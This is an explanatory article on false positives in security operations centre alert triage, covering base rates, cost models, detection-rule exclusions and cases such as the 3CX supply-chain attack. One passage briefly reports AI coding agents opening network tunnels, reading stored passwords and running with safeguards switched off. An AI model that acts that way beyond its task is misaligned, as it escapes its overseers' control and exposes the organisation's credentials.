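# Explanations for Sorting False Positives in AI Threat Detection, and the Cost of Misclassifying Benign Activity

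## Alerts, false positives and why most alerts are benign

Most large organisations run software that monitors their computers and networks for signs of attack. This detector, often a machine-learning model, scores each recorded event and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A person or another program then decides whether to close the alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation, a step security staff call triage. Most alerts concern harmless activity, so triage consists mostly of finding good reasons to close them, but the same queue occasionally contains a real attack.

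Vendors and researchers have proposed attaching an explanation to each alert to make sorting faster and more accurate. A score explanation lists the inputs that moved the detector's score, and by how much. An event explanation describes what happened on the system and why, drawing on logs, asset records and past cases. Either kind helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reports what drove the model's output, and if it helps separate attacks from benign events. Analysts must also be able to use it in the time available and still reject the system's advice when it is wrong. Separating attacks from benign events is hard, partly because people in the field use "false positive" for several different situations.

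### From log entry to closed alert

Suppose an administrator installs a new backup program on a Linux server and starts it. The server writes a log entry with the time, the machine, the user account and the name of the program. A collector copies the entry to a central system, which converts it into the same format as records from other sources.

*Machine learning rules*, Elastic's documentation for a commercial monitoring product, includes a sample rule for events of this kind. A model scores how unusual each process on the organisation's Linux machines is, from 0 to 100. Every 15 minutes the rule checks the recent scores and raises an alert for any that reach 75. If the backup program scores 82, it triggers an alert because it is new and so departs from normal. The score measures the size of that departure, not the probability of an attack.

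Someone chose the threshold of 75. According to Elastic, a setting between 25 and 50 flags more activity, while a higher setting produces fewer alerts that deserve more confidence. Other products show a label instead of the number. Microsoft Defender for Identity, which monitors user accounts, offers High, Medium and Low thresholds, with High as the default to limit false positives. At Low, its detector for password guessing ignores what it has learned about normal behaviour in the organisation and reacts to the smallest possible number of failed passwords. Lowering a threshold catches attacks that score just below the old one, but also a great many harmless events with the same scores.

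The backup alert now goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems and handles alerts. Some organisations staff their own SOC, and others hire a company that serves many customers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour: Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate those that Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden intruders and carry out forensic work. Their main tool is the SIEM (security information and event management system), which combines records from across the organisation. These include data from products that monitor individual machines (endpoint detection and response), monitor network traffic, or compare each user's behaviour with that user's past. Orchestration software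 can carry out routine responses automatically.

A SIEM may also group related alerts. In *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Freitas and Gharib (2024) use "incident" for a group of alerts that share evidence, such as a file or a network address. This matters when reading statistics because one incident can contain a single alert or several hundred.

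A Tier 1 analyst who opens the backup alert wants to know what the server does, who looks after it and whether anybody had planned a change, but the alert usually doesn't contain this information. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes two similar cases from interviews with SOC staff. One team investigated a flood of strange network traffic before learning that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Another spent time on a large connection from a customer to an outside company, then found that the customer had recently bought that company.

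If the analyst finds the change request for the backup program, she marks the alert Resolved and chooses a classification. If she cannot account for the program, she passes the alert to Tier 2. After the alert is closed, her classification is included in the SOC's statistics on false positives and can become training data. For example, Freitas and Gharib trained their triage model on the grades that customers' analysts had given to past incidents.

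### Four outcomes and the rates that go with them

A detector's decision has four possible outcomes. A harmless event is a false positive if it raises an alert and a true negative if it doesn't. An attack is a true positive if it raises an alert and a false negative if it doesn't. Analysts can also produce a false negative by closing the alert on a real attack. The American retailer Target suffered this kind of false negative in 2013, and changing the detector would not have prevented the loss. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's new detection tool flagged the intruders' malware and a team in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but the SOC in Minneapolis took no action.

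Three rates summarise the outcomes:

- Detection rate: the share of attacks that raise an alert, or true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- False-positive rate: the share of harmless events that raise an alert, or false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives).
- Precision: the share of alerts that are real attacks, or true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. An analyst who complains of "99% false positives" means that only 1% of the alerts in the queue are real, which is a precision of 1%. The detector's false-positive rate might still be one in a thousand, because its denominator is all benign events, including the vast number that never raised an alert. Researchers also use different denominators. Ndichu and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of benign alerts that an analyst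 labels malicious, so it measures the triage rather than the detector.

The choice of denominator can flatter a result considerably. In one region, Freitas and Gharib tested their triage model on 9,160 incidents. Customers' analysts had graded 1,149 of these as real attacks, and the model put 220 of the 1,149 into one of its two harmless categories. Freitas and Gharib describe this error as rare, at 2.4%. That is 220 out of all 9,160 incidents. Out of the real attacks it is 19%, which is the figure a SOC manager would want to know. (The deployed product shows a recommendation only when the model is confident enough, for about 41% of incidents, so customers should meet the error less often than the test implies.)

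### Four things called a false positive

The simplest case is a detector error, in which the detector reports something that did not happen. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers try to insert it into web forms, so every sale triggered an alert for a database attack.

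A benign trigger is harmless activity that actually matches what the detector looks for. The new backup program is an example, since the detector looks for unusual processes and found one. Alahmadi and colleagues quote an interviewee who said that "the condition is perfectly matched" but the circumstances are legitimate.

Other alerts come from attacks that fail. For example, a stranger on the internet tries a few hundred passwords against a server without getting in. The detector is right that the activity is malicious, but there is often nothing left for an analyst to do. Earlier researchers named such alerts "irrelevant positives". In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 study of one SOC's records, Yang, Chen and colleagues call them attack attempts and distinguish them from both successful attacks and benign triggers.

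Finally, an alert can be true but unimportant. For example, a server may run an outdated version of Java or use a weak encryption key, and the organisation has knowingly accepted the risk because the server will retire soon. The weakness exists, although nobody is attacking. Alahmadi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues count these alerts as benign triggers, whereas Microsoft advises users of Defender for Endpoint to classify an accurate but unimportant alert as a true positive and then suppress it.

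These distinctions affect how the SOC should respond. Rewriting the rule will stop the furniture alarms, but it would be a poor response to the backup program, because an attacker's new program would look equally unusual and the SOC would want an alert for it. The better response is to record the backup program as an exception.

### One authorised scan, several verdicts

Organisations regularly scan their own networks for weaknesses. A scanner contacts server after server, tries one port after another and probes for known flaws. Attackers do the same when they look for a way in, so a detector for network scanning raises an alert on both.

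Whether the alert on the authorised scan is a false positive depends on the definition. In Microsoft's *View and Manage security alerts*, a false positive means that "the activity didn't happen". The scan did happen, so the alert is a benign true positive, a category Microsoft illustrates with a penetration test (an attack that an organisation commissions on itself). Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks*, which covers a different product, gives the same example but defines a false positive as "confirmed non-malicious activity", which also describes an authorised scan. In a research dataset whose only labels are "attack" and "benign", the alert is a false positive and lowers the detector's precision.

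In *I would like an explanation on Sentinel's case closure*, Klongkaew (2023), a customer, asked what the closing categories in Microsoft's SIEM product meant. A Microsoft employee replied that "false positive" was for alerts from misconfigured rules, and "benign positive" was for real activity that was suspicious but expected. There was also an "undetermined" category, for rare use. Microsoft had made a closing reason compulsory so that customers could measure the quality of their alerts and tune out false positives, but two analysts may still choose different reasons for the same alert. In the region described above, 81% of the mistakes that Freitas and Gharib's model made involved confusing "benign positive" with one of the other two grades. They attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition, which leads analysts to grade inconsistently even within one SOC.

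The same scan is an attack attempt if an outsider runs it and finds no opening, but part of a successful attack if it comes from a machine that an intruder already controls. Yang and colleagues describe a case of the second kind from November 2021, in which an intruder got into a database server through an account without a password. The break-in triggered no alert. The first alert came from the scanning, when the captured server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds.

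The network traffic can be much the same in all of these cases. They differ in who started the scan and whether that person had permission, and those facts are found in a schedule, a contract or a colleague's memory. A score explanation would probably cite the number of machines contacted and the speed for both the authorised scan and the intruder's. Both explanations could be faithful and still not help the analyst tell the two scans apart.

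Even a SOC's own staff can mistake benign activity for an attack. When Yang and colleagues ranked outside addresses by the persistence of their attack attempts, the top one had been active on 573 days. It belonged to an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system.

### How analysts use the term

Academics treat false positives as a central problem of intrusion detection, but in earlier interviews, Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found SOC staff fairly unconcerned about them. To explain this difference, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs for about an hour each.

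Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. Opinion was almost evenly split on whether detection systems were inadequate at finding attacks, with six agreeing and seven disagreeing. It seems odd to say that a tool frequently produces false positives but not call it inadequate.

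In the interviews, one lead analyst said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and that the team still had to look at them. Others distinguished tools that fail from tools that work as designed but are "noisy". A manager at a company that monitors other firms' networks said that its signatures for old Java versions always fire correctly, but they fire often because so many companies have old Java. Another said that what counts as a false positive depends on perception, since a customer who already knew about the activity would call the alarm false. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of what analysts call false positives are benign triggers, and that "99%" should not be read as a measure of how badly the technology performs.

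The distinction is convincing, but the proportion is less so because nobody in the study counted alerts. It is based on the impressions of a few interviewees, especially one incident responder who said benign triggers were very common in his experience. Practitioners' estimates also varied widely. One survey participant reported that one alert in 100 was an actual threat, while another reported 50 in 200. Most of the SOCs were security companies or served customers in Europe, and only two survey participants used machine-learning tools, so the complaints are mostly about hand-written rules.

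### Measured shares at one SOC

Yang and colleagues worked with the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, a team of nine that protects a research network with more than 17,000 users. They collected 115.6 million alerts from the center's network monitoring software between 2018 and 2022, along with the forensic reports on every known successful attack. For the 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, they also tried to determine why each one had fired.

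| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The researchers used a different method for each row. They identified successful attacks from the forensic reports. For attack attempts, they used a system that automatically blocks addresses whose behaviour matches high-confidence patterns, and removed the benign triggers that it had blocked by mistake. Benign triggers took the most work. Two of the SOC's analysts went through the alert categories with the researchers and wrote rules for those with clear evidence of a harmless cause, sometimes after asking the users or administrators concerned. The 49% is a minimum because the unknown quarter may contain more benign triggers. It may also contain detector errors, failed attacks or even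 successful attacks that nobody noticed.

Some of the benign triggers are typical. Penetration tests and audits by outside firms caused 2.7 million alerts, nearly all of them from the rush in early 2022 to check for a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. The SOC's own scheduled scans caused another 194,518. Websites of partner organisations, which NCSA hosted on its own machines under outside names, accounted for 1.4 million. But 2.55 million, more than a third of the category, were notices that logging had failed. These hardly count as harmless activity that resembles an attack, and a SOC can filter them out without needing an explanation for them.

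The 0.01% figure depends heavily on one attack. Three attacks succeeded during the period. The one on the database server set off 1,101 alerts, and the other two set off 12 and 1. Without the database attack, the share would have been about one in a million. The 0.01% precision also depends on counting only successful attacks as real. Counting attempts too raises the precision of the same alerts to at least 27%.

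More alerts would not necessarily have meant fewer missed attacks. Of the 11 successful attacks over the four years, four raised no relevant network alert. The owners of the affected accounts discovered two of these, and other people or tools found the other two. Automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts, but about 13,800 a day remained, and each one that a person opens takes time and attention.

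NCSA is one site with an unusually open network, and the study covers only network alerts. Commercial data look very different. Across the 12 regions that Freitas and Gharib sampled, customers' analysts had graded 19% of incidents as true positives, 35% as false positives and 46% as benign positives. These figures cover only graded incidents, not individual alerts. Freitas and Gharib also capped the number of near-identical incidents they kept, so the most repetitive cases are underrepresented. The share of benign positives ranged from 28% in one region to 70% in another, so no single figure describes SOCs in general. In both datasets, benign but genuine activity was the largest group.

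### The base-rate argument

Most alerts are benign partly because attacks are rare. In 2000, Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts if attacks are rare enough. He first gave the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, when one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do. The base-rate fallacy is forgetting to account for how rare the disease is.

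For a detector, let *b* be the base rate (the share of all events that are attacks), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. A share *b* × *d* of all events are attacks that raise an alert, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* are harmless events that raise one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an alert is a real attack, which is the precision:

precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

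If a network has one million events a day and 10 of them are attacks, a detector that catches 99% of attacks will catch 9.9 a day on average. The share of its alerts that are benign then depends on its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | All alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,010 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 110 | 9% |
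| 0.001% | 10 | 20 | 50% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector correctly passes over 999 of every 1,000 harmless events, but the SOC still gets about 1,010 alerts a day, and 99% of them are false. Catching more attacks hardly changes this, because precision at that false-positive rate would be 1% even if the detector caught every attack. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate has to fall to about the base rate of attacks, which here is one in 100,000.

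Axelsson reached a similar requirement for a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion involving ten records. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, perfect detection would give a precision of 66%, and a more realistic detection rate of 70% would still give 58%. He assumed that staff could tolerate at most 50% false alarms, and suspected that this was generous. This limit has weaker support than the calculations because nobody had tested it with intrusion alerts, so he relied on research on control rooms in power stations and mills.

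A detector with 1% precision is still useful. In the example, the alert raises the chance that an event is an attack from one in 100,000 to about one in 100, which narrows the search a thousandfold. To reach even odds, the analyst needs further evidence about 100 times as likely to appear for an attack as for a harmless event. A change request or the name of the scanner's owner could be evidence of that strength. The list of inputs behind the score mostly cannot, because the detector has already taken those inputs into account. At best, the list will show that the score depends on something irrelevant, such as the words "drop table" in a furniture order.

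Ndichu and colleagues cite NCSA's 0.01% figure as a modern example of the skew Axelsson described. Strictly speaking, the figure is a precision rather than a base rate, because it is a share of alerts, not of all events. But it becomes the base rate for whatever sorts the alerts next. If a second model sorted NCSA's alerts with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, only about 1% of the alerts it passed to analysts would belong to successful attacks.

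Axelsson himself pointed out several of the argument's assumptions. His base rate was a guess. The calculation treats every attack as equally easy to detect, and it requires a fixed definition of an event, because an intrusion is a larger share of a day's events if each event is a whole login session than if it is one line in a log. It also assumes a constant base rate, but the rate varies on real networks. NCSA averaged about 135,000 alerts a day in the first part of the study and 25,000 in the second, and 2.3% of the targeted addresses received 55% of the alerts. A SOC's precision could therefore be far above or below the table's on particular machines or in particular weeks.

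Events are also not independent of each other, so an analyst does not face 1,010 separate puzzles a day, though the averages in the table still hold. One badly written rule can produce hundreds of false alerts that an analyst closes together once she has understood the first. Alerts from an attack also cluster. The captured database server produced 1,100 within four hours, while an average machine at NCSA produced 0.14 in the same length of time. Yang and colleagues looked for ways to use this clustering and found that all three successful attacks in the later period stood out because the affected machine had a rare combination of alerts that day. Three attacks are very few to build a method on, but the combination provides information that no single alert contains.

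## What it costs to misclassify benign activity

Alerts about harmless events cause several kinds of harm. The SOC loses the time analysts spend on them. If an organisation is under attack, its response is delayed because the analyst who should be looking at the real alert is busy with a false one. Analysts who close harmless alerts for months may become inattentive or leave. If somebody acts on a false alert by blocking a program or locking an account, the people who relied on it can't work. When the alert concerns a person, that person may have to answer for something they did not do.

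The analyst's time is the easiest of these costs to estimate. *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann, 2017) cites a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations spent nearly 21,000 hours a year on false alerts, at a cost of about $1.3 million. That is about $62 an hour. The survey is old, but the figure is good enough for a worked example, so the calculations below use $60.

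### When an alert is worth checking

Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being a real attack. Checking a harmless alert costs C_fp. Closing the alert on a real attack costs C_fn, the extra damage the attack does because nobody stopped it at that point. If the analyst checks the alert, the expected waste is (1 − *p*) × C_fp. (This leaves out the cost of dealing with a real attack, which the organisation has to bear whenever it finds out.) If she closes the alert unread, the expected loss is *p* × C_fn. Checking is the cheaper choice when

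*p* × C_fn > (1 − *p*) × C_fp

which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

At $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10. If a missed attack costs $10,000, an alert is worth checking when the probability that it is real exceeds 10 ÷ 10,010, or about 0.1%. In a queue where 99% of the alerts are false, the average probability is 1%, about ten times that threshold. For every 100 alerts, the SOC spends about $990 checking harmless ones and avoids a loss of $10,000.

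The result depends mostly on C_fn, the cost of a missed attack, which nobody knows very well. At $1,000, the threshold rises to 1% and checking the same queue saves barely more than it costs. At $1 million, the threshold falls to one in 100,000. The rule also assumes that a check always recognises an attack. If a check does so only half of the time, it is worth half as much and the threshold doubles.

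C_fn also applies to a single alert, not to a whole attack. The captured database server at NCSA set off 1,101 alerts, so an analyst who wrongly closed one of them would have had 1,100 more chances to catch the attack. One of the other two successful attacks set off only one alert, and closing it would have discarded the only warning. At NCSA's overall precision of 0.01%, ten-dollar checks would cost about $100,000 for each alert that belonged to a successful attack. NCSA did not try to check every alert by hand, and no SOC would at that cost.

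### What changes when staff are short

The network in the earlier example has a million events a day, ten attacks and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its detector raises 1,010 alerts a day, of which 9.9 are real. Reviewing all the alerts at ten minutes each takes 168 hours, which requires 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. Their wages come to $10,100 a day. The attacks would cost $99,000 if nobody caught them, so on these figures alone the organisation should hire the 21 analysts.

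Most organisations don't. Suppose this one has five analysts on duty, who can open 240 alerts a day between them. If they pick alerts at random, they will see two or three of the attacks and leave the other seven or eight in the queue. A harmless alert now costs more than the $10 in wages, because the analyst could have used those ten minutes to open another alert. That other alert has about a 1% chance of being an attack worth $10,000 to catch, so the lost opportunity is worth roughly $100. The shortage of staff has made each false alert ten times as expensive. (Real analysts don't pick at random. They start with the alerts that look worst and close near-identical ones in batches, which narrows the gap.)

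If attaching an explanation to every alert cuts the average check from ten minutes to eight, the fully staffed SOC saves 2,020 minutes a day, or $2,020. But if the explanations also lead analysts to close 5% of the real alerts they would otherwise have escalated, the SOC misses another 0.495 attacks a day, or about one every two days. The explanations then lose money overall if a missed attack costs more than $2,020 ÷ 0.495, or about $4,100. At $10,000 per missed attack, the organisation loses almost $3,000 a day on the explanations, even though minutes per alert would still show an improvement.

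If each missed attack costs $10,000, the explanations do more harm than good when they mislead analysts on more than 2% of real alerts. A rate this low is hard to measure in an experiment that shows each analyst 20 real attacks, because a single extra mistake amounts to 5%. By the same arithmetic, even an explanation that adds two minutes to every check would pay for itself if it stopped analysts from mistakenly closing more than 2% of real attacks.

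The result is different for the understaffed SOC. With eight-minute checks, its five analysts open 300 alerts instead of 240, so they come across 25% more attacks. They could wrongly close up to one in five of the real alerts they open and still catch as many attacks as before. This seems to me the best case for quick but imperfect explanations, but it assumes that the extra 60 alerts are as likely to be attacks as the first 240. If the SOC already opens its most suspicious alerts first, the extra ones will be less likely to be attacks, and it can tolerate far fewer mistakes.

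### How many alerts go unread

Recent surveys suggest that many SOCs are in the second position, although the companies that pay for these surveys usually sell products meant to fix the problem. Davison (2026), in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, reports a survey of 250 IT and security professionals commissioned by Prophet Security, which sells AI for security operations. About three-quarters of their organisations received more than 50 alerts a day, and over a quarter received more than 500. On average, the organisations left 28% of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or staff. Forty per cent had disabled detection rules, or considered doing so, because they couldn't keep up with the alerts.

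The respondents also put the average investigation at 75 minutes. They can't spend that long on every alert, since an organisation with 500 alerts a day would then need 78 analysts on duty. The figure more likely refers to the full investigation of an alert that wasn't dismissed at first look. At $75 per check instead of $10, the threshold for investigating an alert rises to a 0.74% chance that it is an attack, which a queue with 1% precision only just meets.

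In the survey, 60% of respondents said an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. That figure counts organisations with at least one such alert. It doesn't measure how many of the ignored alerts were attacks, which a SOC would need to know to decide how many it can ignore.

Employees' use of AI tools is also creating new kinds of harmless alert. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) presents a security company's count of 16.9 million alerts from its customers. About 73,000 came from AI tools, such as coding agents that open network tunnels and read stored passwords for legitimate work. These alerts were only 0.43% of the total, but they grew by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these, the company classified 94.1% as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02% (about 15 alerts) as real attacks. Most of the "genuine risks" would count as the true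 but unimportant alerts described earlier, or as slightly more important. For example, a coding agent running with its safeguards switched off is worth knowing about, even though nobody has broken in.

Teams that watch cameras and door alarms have similar trouble. In ASIS International's *SOC effectiveness survey* of 300 people responsible for physical security, only 19% said they always met their own targets for response and processing times. This is weaker evidence of overload than it looks, because "always" is a demanding standard.

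### Fatigue

A stream of false alerts plausibly wears people out, but the evidence is thinner than the claim's popularity suggests. According to Security Boulevard's *Security Operations Center (SOC) Performance Falling Short* (2021), more than 70% of SOC staff in another Ponemon survey rated the "pain" of their work at seven or more out of ten. More than 60% of respondents also named turf wars between departments as a main barrier to success, so false alerts can't be the only cause. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites fieldwork by researchers who took jobs as SOC analysts and traced burnout to a cycle of human, technical and managerial problems.

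Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect of false alerts directly. They recruited 52 people, mostly through computing courses and mailing lists at a university, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each participant played a junior analyst and judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. A harmless explanation might be a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

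The second group took about 40% longer, with a median time of 18.8 minutes against 13.4. Their escalations were also much less precise, with a median precision of 0.33 against 0.80. Most of this difference follows from the mix of alerts, although Layman and Roden suggest that analysts make more accurate decisions when fewer alerts are false. Participants in the first group escalated roughly four in five real alerts and one in five false ones. At those rates, an analyst given the second group's 7 real and 43 false alerts would have a precision of about 0.39. The share of correct decisions was nearly the same, at 75% in one group and 76% in the other.

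Arithmetic of this kind doesn't explain the slowdown. Participants spent 21 seconds on each alert in the group with more false alerts and 16 seconds in the other. The slower group may have seen too few real attacks to learn what one looks like, or the false alerts may have been harder to judge.

Layman and Roden found no significant difference in the share of attacks that participants caught, which averaged 78% with fewer false alerts and 69% with more. The second group had only seven real alerts, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The two groups reported the same workload, but the experiment lasted less than an hour and would not have detected fatigue that builds up over months of night shifts.

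### The SOCs that were not troubled

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight analysts and ten managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, and 15 of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue for them. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys. The sample was small and recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, but that alone is a poor reason to dismiss the finding, because people who volunteer to talk about their SOC's problems might be expected to complain more.

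Part of the answer is that interviewees described the complaint as poor visibility of the organisation's devices and network. This was the most common problem in the interviews, raised by 71% of analysts and 60% of managers. One manager had no full inventory of the machines his team protected and said this greatly constrained fast response. Another received alerts from customers' devices that nobody had told his team about. An analyst in this position has to find out what a machine is for before she can close an alert about it. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem at Microsoft, where a detector for programs with deceptive names flagged psping.exe because it resembled the standard Windows tool ping.exe. The investigators eventually learned that Microsoft's own engineers used it.

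Everyone Kokulu and colleagues interviewed also adjusted their tools by hand to stop false positives from coming back. "We have a pretty good cycle for tuning," one manager said. Another said that tuning could remove every false positive, but that the SOC would then miss some real attacks. A SOC that tunes its rules aggressively will have few false positives to complain about. It may also miss more attacks, but its staff couldn't tell an interviewer about those because they wouldn't know about them.

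### How exclusions accumulate

Tuning often means adding an exclusion, a condition under which a rule raises no alert, such as the exception that seemed sensible for the new backup program. Dhananjeyan and U studied what happens to exclusions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of about 3,100 hand-written detection rules that many organisations copy into their own systems. The collection keeps every past version of every rule, so they could follow nine years of changes.

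Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. About half of the removals came within six months, and hardly any came after two years. Exclusions on the only rule covering an attack technique lasted as long as others, but there were only 71 of these, too few to detect a modest difference.

One of the rules watches for programs that load a Windows library for handling shadow copies, the snapshots from which a user can restore lost files. Backup software does this routinely, and ransomware does it just before encrypting a disk. Maintainers added 27 exclusions to the rule, of which 24 remain. They only respelled the other three. In October 2022 they excluded every program in the Program Files folders and asked users, in a comment, to put in the names of the specific programs they run, but the broad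 exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

Dhananjeyan and U's explanation is that people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion removes the alert that would have prompted the review. They haven't tested this, but it fits the pattern of early removals. Also, someone is responsible for adding an exclusion on the day the false alerts arrive, but no one is responsible for removing it.

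The cost threshold applies to exclusions too. If a check costs $10 and a missed attack costs $10,000, an exclusion is worth having as long as fewer than one in 1,000 of the alerts it prevents would have been real. Attackers can raise that proportion after an exclusion is written, which can make it cost more than it saves. Of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64% would cover any program whose author picked the right filename, and the whole collection is public, so attackers can look up which names to use.

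These figures come from SigmaHQ, which isn't a working SOC, and a company might clean up its own copy of the rules more often. One of the researchers also checked a sample by hand and found that 83% of the changes their software had counted as new exclusions were correctly labeled, so the true number is probably nearer 1,360. Even so, the figures show how long a mistake can last if a misleading explanation convinces an analyst to write an exclusion. If she only closes one alert because of it, she may miss one attack, but an exclusion can stay in place for years.

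### 3CX: real alerts taken for false ones

3CX sells telephone software to more than 600,000 organisations, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*. In early 2023, hackers working for North Korea reached the computers 3CX used to build its desktop app and inserted malicious code. The company then signed the app and distributed it as an ordinary update.

On 22 March SentinelOne (2023), whose software monitors individual machines, began to see a spike in detections of the 3CX desktop app. The software quarantined the installers. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that when some customers asked about this on 3CX's forum, moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told them to contact that company. A week later CrowdStrike, another security company, announced that the app was malicious. In its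 *Security incident update*, 3CX says it received third-party reports on 29 March and advises customers to uninstall the app.

By then the malware had been collecting system information and passwords stored in browsers, as NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* describes. It is unclear how much harm the delay caused. BTW Media's *3CX and the seven day warning* reports that one security company found a further backdoor on fewer than ten of the machines it could see, and that the public record doesn't prove anyone at 3CX knowingly ignored conclusive evidence. 3CX later admitted that its handling of such reports "needed significant improvement", and its staff now monitor and escalate them on a company forum, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*.

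The moderators' mistake was natural. The app came from the expected company through the usual channel, had a valid signature, and was used by thousands of other customers. Analysts normally close alerts based on these facts. A change record would have settled the question of the backup program, but here it would have shown a routine update. False alarms were also in the news. Euro Security's *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software* recounts that in the same week Microsoft Defender wrongly flagged legitimate Zoom links and flooded security teams with alerts.

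The app's behaviour was better evidence. A telephone program has little reason to run hidden code and fetch files from a public code repository. Several customers had also seen the same behaviour soon after the same release, which made an isolated error less likely, but somebody had to compare their reports to notice. Elastic told its customers not to create exceptions for the alerts. The malware waited about seven days before fetching its next stage, so a customer who excluded the app after an early alert could also have silenced the later ones.

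### Blocking something harmless

On 21 April 2010, a McAfee antivirus update misidentified svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run, as a virus. On many computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the antivirus software removed the file, and the machines lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a network connection couldn't download the correction, so support staff had to go from machine to machine.

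An automatic response needs a higher threshold than a ten-dollar check by an analyst. Suppose that wrongly removing a file costs $1,000 per machine in repairs and lost work, and missing an attack still costs $10,000. The software should then remove the file only if the chance of an attack is above 1,000 ÷ 11,000, or about 9%. That is 90 times the threshold for having an analyst check it. Even 9% is too low for an update that goes to every customer, because the errors all happen at once and there may not be enough staff to repair the damage. Language-model agents that can isolate machines without human approval raise the same problem.

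During the 3CX attack, the security company Huntress sent customers 2,783 reports of infected machines, but chose not to isolate all the machines automatically because that could have cut off customers' telephones. Although the detections were correct, automatic isolation might have been the wrong response.

Smaller interruptions also add up. Siva Kumar and colleagues built a detector for logins from unusual places, which would make users confirm their identity again. The first version had a false-positive rate of 28%, which meant that 280 million logins were flagged as suspicious. If each had led to a prompt that took ten seconds to answer, users would have lost nearly 780,000 hours, and the SOC's budget would not have included any of that time. The team then added rules to recognise company networks, mobile networks and likely holidays, and the rate fell below 0.001%.

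### A gun alert at a school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, an AI system that looks for weapons in camera footage flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding an empty crisp packet at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was outside with friends after football practice.

The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who did not realise this, reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, made the student get on the ground and handcuffed him. They searched him and found nothing. Omnilert, which makes the system, said the process had worked as intended.

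The triage worked in the sense that the people reviewing the image quickly reached the right answer, but their answer didn't reach the principal in time. An explanation attached to the original alert would have helped only if she had seen it, and a clear notice of the cancellation would have helped more.

The case also shows why it is hard to choose C_fp. A missed gun could lead to deaths, so it makes sense to have someone check an image even when the chance of a weapon is tiny. Sending armed police to a teenager can also lead to a death, and calls for much stronger evidence. The school and the vendor set the system's sensitivity, but the student bears most of the harm from a false alarm. If the school and vendor count only the harm to themselves, they will set the threshold too low.

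### Four conditions for a useful explanation

An explanation can reduce these costs only if it is faithful. In the furniture shop case, the analyst needed to know that the detector had reacted to the words "drop table". A more plausible explanation, such as an unusual number of requests, would have sent her to investigate the wrong thing and left the bad rule in place. An event explanation must likewise match the logs and other records.

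An explanation must also help separate attacks from benign events. If 1% of the alerts in a queue are real attacks, an analyst who wants to close one safely has to bring the probability that it is an attack below 0.1%. This takes evidence about ten times as common among harmless alerts as among attacks. A valid signature from a known company might ordinarily be that strong, but it couldn't help identify the 3CX attack because the attackers' version of the app had one too.

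Analysts need to be able to use the explanation in the time available. If it takes three minutes to read for each alert and saves two minutes of other work, the SOC with 1,010 alerts a day loses about $1,000 a day in wages. An understaffed SOC would leave more alerts unopened instead.

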